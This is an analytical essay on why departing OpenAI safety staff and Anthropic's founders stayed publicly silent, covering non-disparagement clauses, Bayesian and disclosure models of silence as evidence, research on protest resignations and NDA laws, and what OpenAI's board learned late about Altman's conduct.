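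This is sensible career advice, since a vice president who has lost the argument with his chief executive may well achieve more elsewhere. But it doesn't follow that he should hide what he knows from the people who have to supervise that chief executive. He can tell a director that a particular statement was false without trying to change anyone's vision. The public also needs evidence to judge a company. Customers can see whether a model writes good code, but they can't see whether a safety team had enough time to test it, so the market had little evidence on the questions that mattered most to those who left.

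Competitors can also copy weaker practices. Goldman reported that Anthropic had recently revised its scaling policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe.

### People who were free to speak

If the non-disparagement clause kept people quiet, former staff who never signed it should have spoken sooner and in more detail than those who did. At least five people with ties to OpenAI have said the clause does not apply to them: Irving, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe, Evan Hubinger, and Holden Karnofsky, a former director who is married to Daniela Amodei. The table compares them with Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, and several people who signed or probably signed. The last column uses the same grades as before.

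| Person | Non-disparagement clause | When they criticised how OpenAI was run | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Never signed | November 2023 | General criticism |
| Gretchen Krueger | Does not apply to her | May 2024, eight days after resigning | General criticism |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Does not apply to him | No prominent criticism by mid-2024 | No comment |
| Evan Hubinger | Does not apply to him | No prominent criticism by mid-2024 | No comment |
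| Holden Karnofsky | Never signed | No prominent criticism by mid-2024 | No comment |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign | May and June 2024 | Mostly general criticism |
| Beth Barnes | Signed, released in 2024 | After her release, about labs as a group | General criticism |
| Jacob Hilton | Signed, released in 2024 | After his release, about the exit agreements | Specific, about documents already public |
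| Dario Amodei | Probably a mutual clause | Openly from March 2025 | General criticism |

Irving left before any of his OpenAI equity had vested, so the company had nothing to take back. He later worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group. In his 2023 posts, he wrote that Altman had lied to him several times and had treated others worse, but he did not describe the lies. He spoke only when Altman's dismissal had made the subject unavoidable, years after leaving OpenAI.

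Krueger was quicker, resigning on 14 May 2024 and announcing it on 22 May, the day Vox published OpenAI's exit documents. Business Insider reported that she asked for improvements in decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and "the care with which we use our own technology". Her list was too general for a director to tell which decision had gone wrong.

Kokotajlo spoke at greater length, and that June he and other current and former employees took their complaints to *The New York Times*. But Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed, and counted only one specific claim from Kokotajlo. We would expect this from Barnes's account, since refusing the exit agreement did not lift the duty of confidentiality.

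Two of the five criticised OpenAI, and neither gave a checkable fact. Even if the five were a random sample of everyone who had not signed, the true share of critics could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. They are not a random sample, because they are people whom others noticed or who wanted it known that they were free to speak. Hubinger had only been an intern at OpenAI, so he may have had little to report, and he now works for Anthropic. Karnofsky had family reasons for caution. Kokotajlo probably refused to sign because he wanted to be able to speak, in which case his refusal did not cause his criticism.

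The people who signed are even harder to study. With few exceptions, the public knows that someone signed only because that person spoke up after being released. Those who signed and stayed quiet are missing from the public record, so nobody can work out what share of signatories would have spoken without the clause.

Some people who had never signed the clause also kept quiet, including a former director who certainly had things to report. Even in a sample this poor, that is enough to rule out the clause as the only reason people stayed silent. But the sample can't show that the clause made no difference. It may have been the deciding factor for someone with a million dollars in vested units and no new company to run.

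### Earlier research on leaving quietly

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can either leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to fix it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and complain. He also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most effective critics. OpenAI lost much of its safety leadership in this way within a few weeks.

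Someone who has left can still complain. City Ethics, a group concerned with local government, calls this "voice after exit" and cites Hirschman's observation that most departing officials instead give private reasons for going. Hirschman at first thought that leaving was easy and speaking out was hard, because complaining takes time and effort and everyone shares the benefit. In a later essay, he wrote that the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 had made him reconsider, because people sometimes find speaking out rewarding in itself. His original view seems closer to the truth for Anthropic's founders, since describing OpenAI's failings in detail would have brought them mostly legal bills, and they could find purpose and wealth in building a company.

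In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck measured how rarely senior American and British government officials spoke out after resigning during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official made criticism that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, set out their figures and disputed most of their conclusions.

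| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned in public protest | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8 percent of the Americans who resigned in protest ever worked in government again, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. In Britain, protest did no visible harm to a career. Weisband and Franck attributed the difference to the position ministers are in when they resign. A British minister keeps a seat in Parliament, and with it an income, a platform and colleagues who expect an explanation, while an American cabinet secretary has no seat in Congress to fall back on. They also blamed an American ethic of "team play", and they proposed changing the constitution so that members of Congress would fill the cabinet.

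Shapiro thought the numbers did not support this conclusion. They don't show whether a protester failed to return because he had protested, because another party had taken power, or because he was sick of government. The American percentages could also come from as few as 34 protesters, one of whom regained equal rank. He added that people who resign quietly aren't necessarily timid. Dean Acheson left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy and made his disagreement plain to the president, but he did not think he had the right to wreck an elected leader's policy with a public row.

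By Weisband and Franck's definition, Amodei resigned quietly, since their two-year window closed in December 2022 and he was still speaking warmly of OpenAI that spring. Yet he was better placed to speak out than the American officials they studied. Like a British minister, he still had a platform after he left. He had his own income, staff and audience, and did not need OpenAI to take him back. But Members of Parliament expect a minister to explain his resignation, and his former colleagues have the standing to question him. Nobody had that role when Amodei left OpenAI, and his new platform was a company that competed with it.

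Expectations of this kind can change. When Anthony Lake and three other aides left Henry Kissinger's staff in 1970 over Cambodia, they did not publicise their reasons (The Intercept, 2017). In Donald Trump's first term, more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle, according to the law professor Kathleen Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021), and many published letters or articles explaining why. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington counted about 70 more public resignations in the first months of his second term (*Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*). Neither count includes officials who left quietly, so neither can update the figure of 8.7 percent, but they show that many Americans will explain their resignations once others have done so.

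Clark found that many of these officials acted together, and that a group of powerful people can achieve the most by threatening to resign before the harm is done. The Anthropic group also left together, and its members were hard for OpenAI to replace, which gave them bargaining power. They used at least part of it to negotiate the terms of their departure.

### The case for discretion, and the reply

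A defender of the leavers could say that they chose influence over publicity. A company's researchers, investors and perhaps directors will still take calls from someone who has not denounced it. Thomas Jefferson is a respectable precedent. As Shapiro pointed out, Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president, though he had already encouraged James Madison to argue in print against a policy they both opposed. Jefferson later led the opposition party that eventually defeated that policy. Anthropic's founders also left politely and built an alternative.

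Fairness was another reason to stay quiet. A company often can't answer an accusation about a personnel decision without exposing other employees. Shapiro noted that a president in a similar position tends to attack the critic instead, so the public learns about the critic's character and little about the policy. A public dispute also risked intensifying the race to build AGI. In 2021 relatively few people outside the field took the prospect of AGI seriously, and a loud quarrel between its leading developers might have drawn in more competitors and made each side keener to beat the other.

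These are good reasons not to hold an angry press conference, but weaker reasons for withholding the facts from everybody who could have acted on them. Private influence had apparently already failed once. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out (quoted in Willison, *22nd November 2023*, 2023). Three people told the newspaper that the group left after this attempt failed. A second attempt would have needed better evidence or different directors, and friendly public statements made it harder for anyone new to see a problem.

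According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as Fortune (2025) reported, the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Those people heard a far more serious account than the public did, and Altman had no opportunity to answer it. This makes the Amodeis' public silence hard to defend as fairness to people who can't reply. Voss's posts also suggest that OpenAI's employees were able to defend their leaders once somebody criticised them openly.

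The comparison with Jefferson breaks down for the same reason. Voters could read about Washington's foreign policy and judge it themselves, but OpenAI made its important decisions in private.

The leavers joined the race themselves when they founded a company to build the same technology, and their restraint only delayed a feud until both companies were much larger. The defence also fails partly because the leavers had an option besides silence and a public row. They could have sent every director a dated account of one or two decisions, along with the documents that OpenAI already held. That would have given Altman specific claims to answer without giving newspapers a story.

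## What an outsider can infer from a silent departure

Most people outside OpenAI had little to go on except the departures and a few friendly remarks. When senior staff resign without complaint, their silence suggests that nothing was badly wrong only if they would probably have complained otherwise.

### Silence as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose an outsider hears that a senior researcher has left a lab, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lab has a serious safety problem. Months pass without any criticism from the researcher. To revise the estimate, the outsider has to judge how often people who leave stay silent when there is a serious problem, and how often they do when there is none.

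Suppose leavers who are free to speak stay silent 30 percent of the time if their lab has a problem and 90 percent of the time if it doesn't. Among 200 such departures, half from troubled labs and half from sound ones, 30 silent leavers would come from troubled labs and 90 from sound ones. Silence therefore lowers the estimated chance that a leaver's lab is troubled from 50 percent to 25 percent (30 out of 120).

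Now suppose that every leaver has signed a contract that forbids criticism, and that they stay silent 95 percent of the time if there is a problem and 99 percent if there isn't. The same 200 departures then produce 95 silent leavers from troubled labs and 99 from sound ones, so a leaver's silence lowers the estimated chance of a problem only from 50 percent to 49 percent.

The gap widens when more people leave silently. If three people who are free to speak decide separately whether to do so, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, at a troubled lab and 72.9 percent at a sound one. Their silence lowers the estimated chance that the lab is troubled to about 4 percent. If all three are under contract, the chances of silence are 86 and 97 percent, and the estimate is 47 percent.

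| | Leavers are free to speak | A contract forbids criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Silent if the lab has a serious problem | 30% | 95% |
| Silent if it has none | 90% | 99% |
| Estimate after one silent leaver | 25% | 49% |
| Estimate after three, deciding separately | 4% | 47% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but the ratio between them matters. A departing employee who is free to speak is three times as likely to stay silent after leaving a sound lab as after leaving a troubled one, while one under contract is almost equally likely to stay silent in either case.

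The contract does much less to weaken criticism as evidence. One critic raises the estimate to 88 percent if leavers are free to speak and to 83 percent if they are under contract. But only six of the leavers under contract would speak, compared with 80 of the 200 who are free to.

### Why the secrecy of the contract matters

An outsider who knew about the contract would use the right-hand column and stay close to 50 percent. Someone who mistakenly uses the left-hand column for people who belong in the right-hand one ends up at 4 percent when the evidence supports 47, and grows more confident with each silent departure. Former staff couldn't correct this mistake because OpenAI's exit agreement was itself secret.

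Even a slight suspicion would have helped. If the outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the lab makes everyone sign such a contract, three silent leavers bring the estimate down to 13 percent instead of 4. If the outsider thinks the chance is 50 percent, the estimate falls only to 34 percent. The silence should also raise that 50 percent suspicion to about 71 percent, because three leavers are more likely to all stay silent if they are banned from criticizing the lab than if they are free to speak.

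The 4 percent figure also assumes that the three leavers were independent, but Anthropic's founders were not. They left together, negotiated together and went to work for the same company. If three people jointly decide to say nothing, their silence counts as one piece of evidence, and an outsider's estimate is 25 percent even if they are free to speak. If there is an even chance that they decided jointly, the estimate is 17 percent. Paul Christiano went elsewhere, so his silence was more separate evidence, though he shared friends and a professional world with the founders.

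Reasons to stay quiet other than a contract have a similar effect. A founder running a rival company might stay silent 80 percent of the time if there was a problem and 95 percent if there wasn't, so that silence would lower the estimated chance of a problem only to 46 percent. But outsiders could see that Dario Amodei ran a competitor and allow for that when interpreting his silence, whereas they couldn't allow for a contract they had never heard of.

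### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a theory of what people should conclude when someone who may have information doesn't reveal it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller if they know the seller has information about the product and could prove it for free.

In a simple example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each has a certificate of its quality that the owner can show or hide. If buyers assume that a car whose certificate is hidden is average, they will offer 50 for it. Every owner whose car is better than 50 then shows the certificate. The remaining cars average 25, so buyers lower their offer to 25, and the owners of cars above 25 show their certificates too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the owner of the worst car hides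 the certificate.

The process stops early if some owners have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the company earns. He answered that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one.

In the car example, suppose that half the owners have no certificate and can't prove it. Let T be the price of a car sold without one. Owners with a certificate hide it only if their car is worth less than T, and those cars average T/2. Buyers therefore pay the average of two kinds of car, those whose owners have no certificate and those whose owners are hiding a bad one:

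T = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × T/100 × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T/100)

The solution is about 41, so a silent seller gets only 9 points less than an average car is worth. If only one owner in ten has no certificate, the price is 24, not zero. When even a fairly small number of people can't speak, many others who could speak can stay silent without outsiders assuming the worst.

These sellers are describing their own goods, so their silence suggests that something is wrong with the car. A leaver is describing a former employer and usually speaks up to complain, so in the Bayesian example the silence of a leaver who is free to speak is evidence in the lab's favour. The unravelling argument applies more directly to the lab. A lab with harmless exit papers could have published them, and outsiders could have been suspicious of one that refused, but only if they knew the papers were worth asking about.

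Dye's argument applies to the staff who left, except that the investors in his model know some managers have nothing to disclose and allow for this when they interpret silence. In 2021 most outsiders did not know that some of OpenAI's former staff might be unable to criticise it, so they had no reason to make a similar allowance.

People also rely on whatever else they have been told. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a 2026 working paper, describes a laboratory experiment in which receivers saw a public signal related to what a sender privately knew. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less often, and receivers guessed more favourably about those who had disclosed nothing. The signal could leave receivers worse informed than having no signal. OpenAI's warm announcement of December 2020 may have had a similar effect on people wondering why nobody was complaining. The experiment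 doesn't establish that, since its senders were reporting on their own information and not on a former employer.

### How readers interpreted the silence

With so little testimony, people discussing the 2020–2021 departures sometimes relied on headcounts. In an online discussion in 2022, one participant noted that OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the end of 2020, of whom four still worked there and none had gone to Anthropic. Another accepted the count but thought it was misleading, because many people who cared about safety had worked in other roles and had disagreed strongly with the leadership. Outsiders could not tell from a headcount which of them was closer to the truth.

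A former employee wrote in the same discussion that safety-focused staff had objected to several decisions that sped up AI development, and that these objections were related to many of the departures, though not directly to the writer's own. This criticism is still general, since it names no decision, but it would have given an outsider who read it a good reason to stop treating the founders' politeness as a sign that all was well.

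The exit agreements weren't entirely secret. Almost two years before Kelsey Piper's report, another participant was already troubled by the non-disparagement agreements that people had signed with OpenAI. The participant reasoned that these agreements would keep well-informed people from writing critical comments, so the lack of such comments was weaker evidence than one would hope. This was correct Bayesian reasoning, but it depended on knowing about the agreements, which most readers did not.

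By May 2024, more people had begun to suspect that a contract was keeping former staff silent. William Saunders, who had managed a team of four at OpenAI, posted a short statement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He described his work and said that he had resigned on 15 February. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post now, he answered "No comment." Another reader asked whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement on leaving, and added that a "no comment" or no answer would probably mean yes.

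The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in a reply to Saunders. He thought it was safe to infer from the "conspicuous and repeated silence" of former staff that they had signed an agreement that also barred them from mentioning it. He guessed that OpenAI had tied the agreement to their profit participation units. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the statement appeared under the name William_S, a reader also presumed that Saunders had a non-disclosure agreement and could not talk about it. Piper's report soon confirmed that they were right.

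Outsiders could learn more by asking former staff whether they had signed an agreement restricting what they could say than by trying to judge the lab's safety from their silence. Someone who has signed nothing can answer "no" without revealing a secret or criticising anybody. Suppose that half of the people who had signed nothing would answer, and that nobody under a secret agreement would. If three people decide separately and all avoid the question, the chance of an agreement rises from 50 to 89 percent.

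Readers found it harder to work out what the agreement kept former staff from saying. One suggested that nothing had leaked because there was nothing to leak, and that people had left over ordinary office politics. Another answered that if all was well, former staff could have reassured many people by saying so, which would also have helped OpenAI. This is the unravelling argument, which has some force even for people under contract, because a non-disparagement clause doesn't forbid praise. But people often praise a former employer out of politeness, as Amodei did in 2020, so readers could not have learned much from praise either.

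A third reader guessed that many subtle problems had added up, and that nobody was hiding a single shocking fact. This seems the most sensible interpretation, because a contract that stops people from complaining about priorities or management probably wouldn't stop most of them from warning of an imminent disaster. If someone under contract would stay silent about a disaster only 20 percent of the time, silence is fairly strong evidence that none is coming. It is very weak evidence about whether there were ordinary failures that a board could still correct. Saunders did have criticisms of OpenAI, and he made them public later in 2024.

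### The canary proposal

On 30 May 2024, after OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which proposed a way to find out who was still bound by one. The name comes from warrant canaries. American agencies can order a company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to tell anyone, so some companies post a notice that they have never received such an order. If an order arrives, the company takes the notice down, and customers can infer that it has received one.

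The proposal for OpenAI was simpler. Former employees who were free to criticise the company would say so, and the organisers would record it in a public spreadsheet. As one commenter explained, if Bob and Joe report that OpenAI has released them and Alice doesn't, her silence becomes more conspicuous. She has broken no promise, because only Bob and Joe have spoken.

Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they, like Geoffrey Irving, had never signed, and aysja removed all three from a list of people in influential posts who might be under contract.

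But the method works only if most free people take part. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Alice is under contract. If 80 percent of free former staff report that they are free, her silence raises that chance to 83 percent. The post counted seven people who had said the terms didn't apply to them, out of more than 500 who might have signed. If Piper was right that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, only one or two free people in a hundred had said they were free, and Alice's silence raises the chance that she is under contract by less than one percentage point.

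Jacob Hilton gave ordinary reasons for the low response: some former staff still worried about retaliation or the legal position, some were taking their time over what to say, and most didn't want to be publicly associated with a controversy. Piper wasn't surprised by the response either. Aysja could accept this from junior staff, but not from people in policy and testing jobs, who needed the public to trust their judgement of OpenAI.

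The canary proposal also had a legal weakness. Warrant canaries depend on the American government having much less power to force people to lie than to keep them quiet, and one commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* doubted that the same protection applies to a private contract. A company that knew about the proposal could require former staff by contract to say they were free to speak, although a court might refuse to enforce that requirement.

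Hilton and others also disagreed over what would count as evidence that the contract had influenced someone. One commenter did not want to accuse anyone of a serious breach of trust without an example, such as a bland public remark about OpenAI from a person who turned out to have known something bad. Another asked how anyone could find such an example, since a person who obeys the contract appears to have nothing bad to say.

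### What workers wrote after three states limited the contracts

Researchers can study this problem when a change in the law frees people under contract to talk. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, did this with laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect in 2019 and 2020. The California and Illinois laws stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, and New Jersey's covered discrimination, retaliation and harassment. The researchers looked at what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. They treated non-disparagement clauses as part of non-disclosure agreements because companies often combine them.

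Sockin and colleagues compared industries where such agreements are common with industries where they are rarer. In pay survey data, the agreements covered 41 percent of workers in construction and 70 percent in professional and technical services. The researchers then checked whether the gap between the two groups of industries changed more in the three states than in the rest of the country. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the three states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time. The main analysis covered about 3.7 million reviews.

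In an industry with average use of the agreements, the laws lowered employers' ratings by about 0.16 stars out of five, or 4.7 percent. One-star reviews became 16 percent more common and five-star reviews 14.5 percent less common. Workers wrote about 8 percent more on the drawbacks of their jobs but no more on the advantages. Reviews that mentioned harassment or bullying rose by 22 percent, from a base of about 2 percent of reviews. People who left a poor review were 23 percent less likely to hide their job title. The final version of the study came out in 2026, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports slightly larger effects, with ratings down about 6 percent and mentions of harassment up 24 percent.

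Ratings could also have fallen because workplaces got worse, but other research makes that less likely. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states passed laws of this kind. Workers were apparently reporting more of the problems that already existed.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that companies affected by such laws also received more news coverage, which was more negative in tone and drew a stronger reaction from investors. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. OpenAI in 2020 was small and much less famous than it is now, so a similar law might have produced few extra stories about it.

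This is good evidence that contracts that keep workers quiet make employers look better than they are, and there is no obvious reason AI labs would be an exception. Sockin and colleagues also found, with less certainty, that ratings of employers in the same labour market spread further apart after the laws. Bad employers had been harder to tell from good ones while workers at both kept quiet. A lab that let departing staff speak would likewise have been hard to tell from one that secretly forbade it.

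The size of the effect is harder to apply to OpenAI. In the Bayesian example, the contract cuts the share of leavers who speak about a serious problem from 70 percent to 5 percent. The Glassdoor results show a much smaller effect, with one-star reviews rising by about 2 percentage points. That may understate what OpenAI's contract did, because anonymity already gave Glassdoor's reviewers some protection and few of them stood to lose a million dollars in vested equity. By contrast, everyone in the field knew who had left OpenAI. Those who left also had loyalties and business interests that no change in the law would have removed.

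The laws protected only people who spoke about unlawful conduct at work, so they also would not have covered most of what safety staff knew. California's 2019 law was already in force when Anthropic's founders resigned in San Francisco. But it applied to agreements that employers required in return for a job, a raise or a bonus, whereas the founders were negotiating the terms of their departure.

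## What OpenAI's board could and could not learn

OpenAI's directors could call anyone who resigned, question the people who stayed, and read the company's contracts and emails. The public silence of the staff who left in 2020–2021 therefore limited what the board could learn only if those staff were also silent in private, and at least some of them seem to have complained to directors before leaving.

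### Who sat on the board

In December 2020 the board had eight members. By the time it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, two people had joined and four had left.

| Director | Main job | December 2020 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | On the board | Dismissed |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI executive and chairman of the board | On the board | Removed from the board |
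| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | On the board | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | On the board | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | On the board since 2018 | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder | On the board | Left in 2021 |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | On the board | Left in 2023 |
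| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink | Joined during 2020 | Left in 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former congressman | Joined in 2021 | Left in 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University | Joined in late 2021 | Voted to dismiss Altman |

Several of the directors who left cited conflicts of interest, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Only Hurd and Toner joined the board after the safety staff had left. Three of the four people who voted against Altman in 2023 had therefore been directors throughout the 2020 quarrel, and one of them, Sutskever, had taken part in it.

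The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined, but she said it could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever recalled seeing her at the office about as often as the board met.

### What directors heard in 2020

In 2023, *The New York Times* reported a failed attempt to have the board remove Altman. Two later investigations give inside accounts of what looks like the same episode. Both describe a meeting at which Altman confronted Dario and Daniela Amodei.

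*Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, in which Altman called the Amodei siblings into a conference room in 2020 and accused them of organising negative feedback about him to the board, and the meeting ended in shouting. In *The New Yorker*'s account, which draws on Amodei's notes and is quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying anything like that. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied making the accusation, and Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman told the magazine that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the two only of "political behavior".

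A board that has to judge its chief executive needs employees who will tell it when something is wrong. But if an employee tells directors that they have lost confidence in him, some people may call it feedback and others may call it plotting. If Altman did treat feedback to directors as a plot, other employees had a reason to keep theirs to themselves. He could also fairly object, though, if two vice presidents were gathering complaints behind his back to take over the company.

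The public accounts do not establish what the feedback was, which directors received it, or whether any investigated. A director who heard only that the research team was unhappy with Altman would have learned much less than one who saw a contract or an email.

According to Harvey, Amodei also said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again, and he got neither. Reporting to the directors would have given them a regular account of research and safety that did not pass through Altman. Many companies have a similar arrangement for their internal auditors, who report to a committee of directors so that the chief executive cannot filter their findings.

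Brockman chaired the board, so Amodei was asking to report to a body led by the man he refused to work with. Sutskever remembered the demands as larger and less principled. In a memo he later wrote for the directors, he said Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He testified that he did not know the precise conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. A director who heard both descriptions in 2020 could easily have concluded that this was a fight over who ran the research department.

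### Karnofsky's position and his disputed vote

Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was the director most likely to hear the Amodeis' side. He got his seat through Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. It isn't publicly known what he learned at home or passed on to the other directors.

He was also the director whose warnings the others could most easily discount. Until December 2020, any warning from him would have supported his wife and brother-in-law in an office dispute. After that, his family was founding a competitor, and anything he said against Altman might have helped it. A well-run board asks a director in that position to stay out of the discussion. The departing staff's closest personal link to the board was therefore of little use when they had the most to report, and it ended when he left the board in 2021.

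Karnofsky had earlier objected to Altman's plan to set up OpenAI's capped-profit company, arguing that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit's share. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the *New Yorker* passages quoted by Zvi. Notes made at the time record him as voting against the plan. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissenting vote "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The official minutes record his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent.

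OpenAI disputes this. It told the magazine that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and it supplied the minutes. The minutes can't settle the question, since the complaint is that someone recorded the vote wrongly. The employees' memories are better evidence, but the meeting was about seven years earlier, and their accounts conflict with notes written at the time. A "no" vote seems somewhat more likely on the quoted evidence. A statement from Karnofsky about whether he agreed to the change would help more than further recollections from staff.

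Toner, who joined the board in 2021, could have read in the minutes that a director had abstained, but people abstain for many harmless reasons, including a family connection. A recorded vote against the structure would have prompted her, or anyone else who joined later, to ask him why.

### What Amodei wrote down

Amodei's private notes, which *The New Yorker* drew on in April 2026, run to more than 200 pages.

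In its charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project came closer to building AGI safely. Tech Brew reports that Amodei had argued for this "merge and assist" clause and made protecting it his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investment in 2019. Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger.

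In Amodei's view, this one term betrayed "eighty per cent of the charter". When he raised it with Altman, Altman told him that the contract contained no such term. Amodei then read out the clause, and in the end he had a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

Amodei may have exaggerated the damage. A veto over mergers would not necessarily stop a company from dropping out of the race and lending its researchers to a rival, though it would make a merger, the most complete form of help, depend on Microsoft's consent. But the veto is a specific, checkable fact, unlike anything he said in his interviews up to 2026. A director could have asked for the contract, found the provision and compared it with the charter in an afternoon, without relying on Amodei's word. The contract would not have shown what Altman said about it, but the director could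 have asked a witness. It is not publicly known whether Amodei told any outside director about the veto in 2019 or 2020.

The notes also contain the confrontation over the alleged coup, and Amodei's conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

Amodei knew of another arrangement that directly concerned the board. Altman had privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive and would resign if both of them thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact to *The New Yorker*, though Altman disputed that he had traded it for the title, and Brockman called it an informal and "purely altruistic" offer. Harvey reports that Amodei discovered a handshake deal of this kind after Altman had assured him that the two men would have no authority over him. Only the whole board has the power to remove a chief executive, and according to *The New Yorker*, the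 directors were alarmed when they eventually learned that Altman had in effect appointed a second board.

The magazine's reporters found no single piece of conclusive evidence in Amodei's notes or in the documents Sutskever later compiled. They found accounts of many alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job, that a reader might dismiss individually. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) adds that some directors took "the documents" as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. That summary groups the two men's papers together, so it does not show that any director had read Amodei's notes before 2026.

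### What the board found out late

In the spring of 2026, former directors testified in *Musk v. Altman* about what Altman had kept from them. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission, but the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The directors' evidence came out at trial and in depositions, which are pretrial interviews under oath.

The best-known example is the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which Toner learned about from screenshots on Twitter, according to live notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company. Zilis said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch of that size "without any semblance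 of board communication".

OpenAI was in a hurry, partly because of the people who had left. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, but rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic led Altman to order one as fast as possible, giving staff about two weeks. The rush helps explain why nobody prepared a paper for the directors, but not why nobody sent them an email.

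OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release, but Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for that review. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman did not mention the test during many hours of briefing the directors, and McCauley found out when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said "it just was kind of completely ignored."

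Directors also found out indirectly about Altman's connection with the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. According to extracts from Toner's deposition published in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, other guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it had conflicts of interest. He asked the board by email, and directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Until then, Altman had counted as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

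| What directors had not known | How they found out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter |
| Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety review | An employee approached McCauley after a meeting |
| Altman owned the startup fund | Guests questioned D'Angelo at a dinner |
| OpenAI's lawyers had reportedly not exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Screenshots from inside the company |

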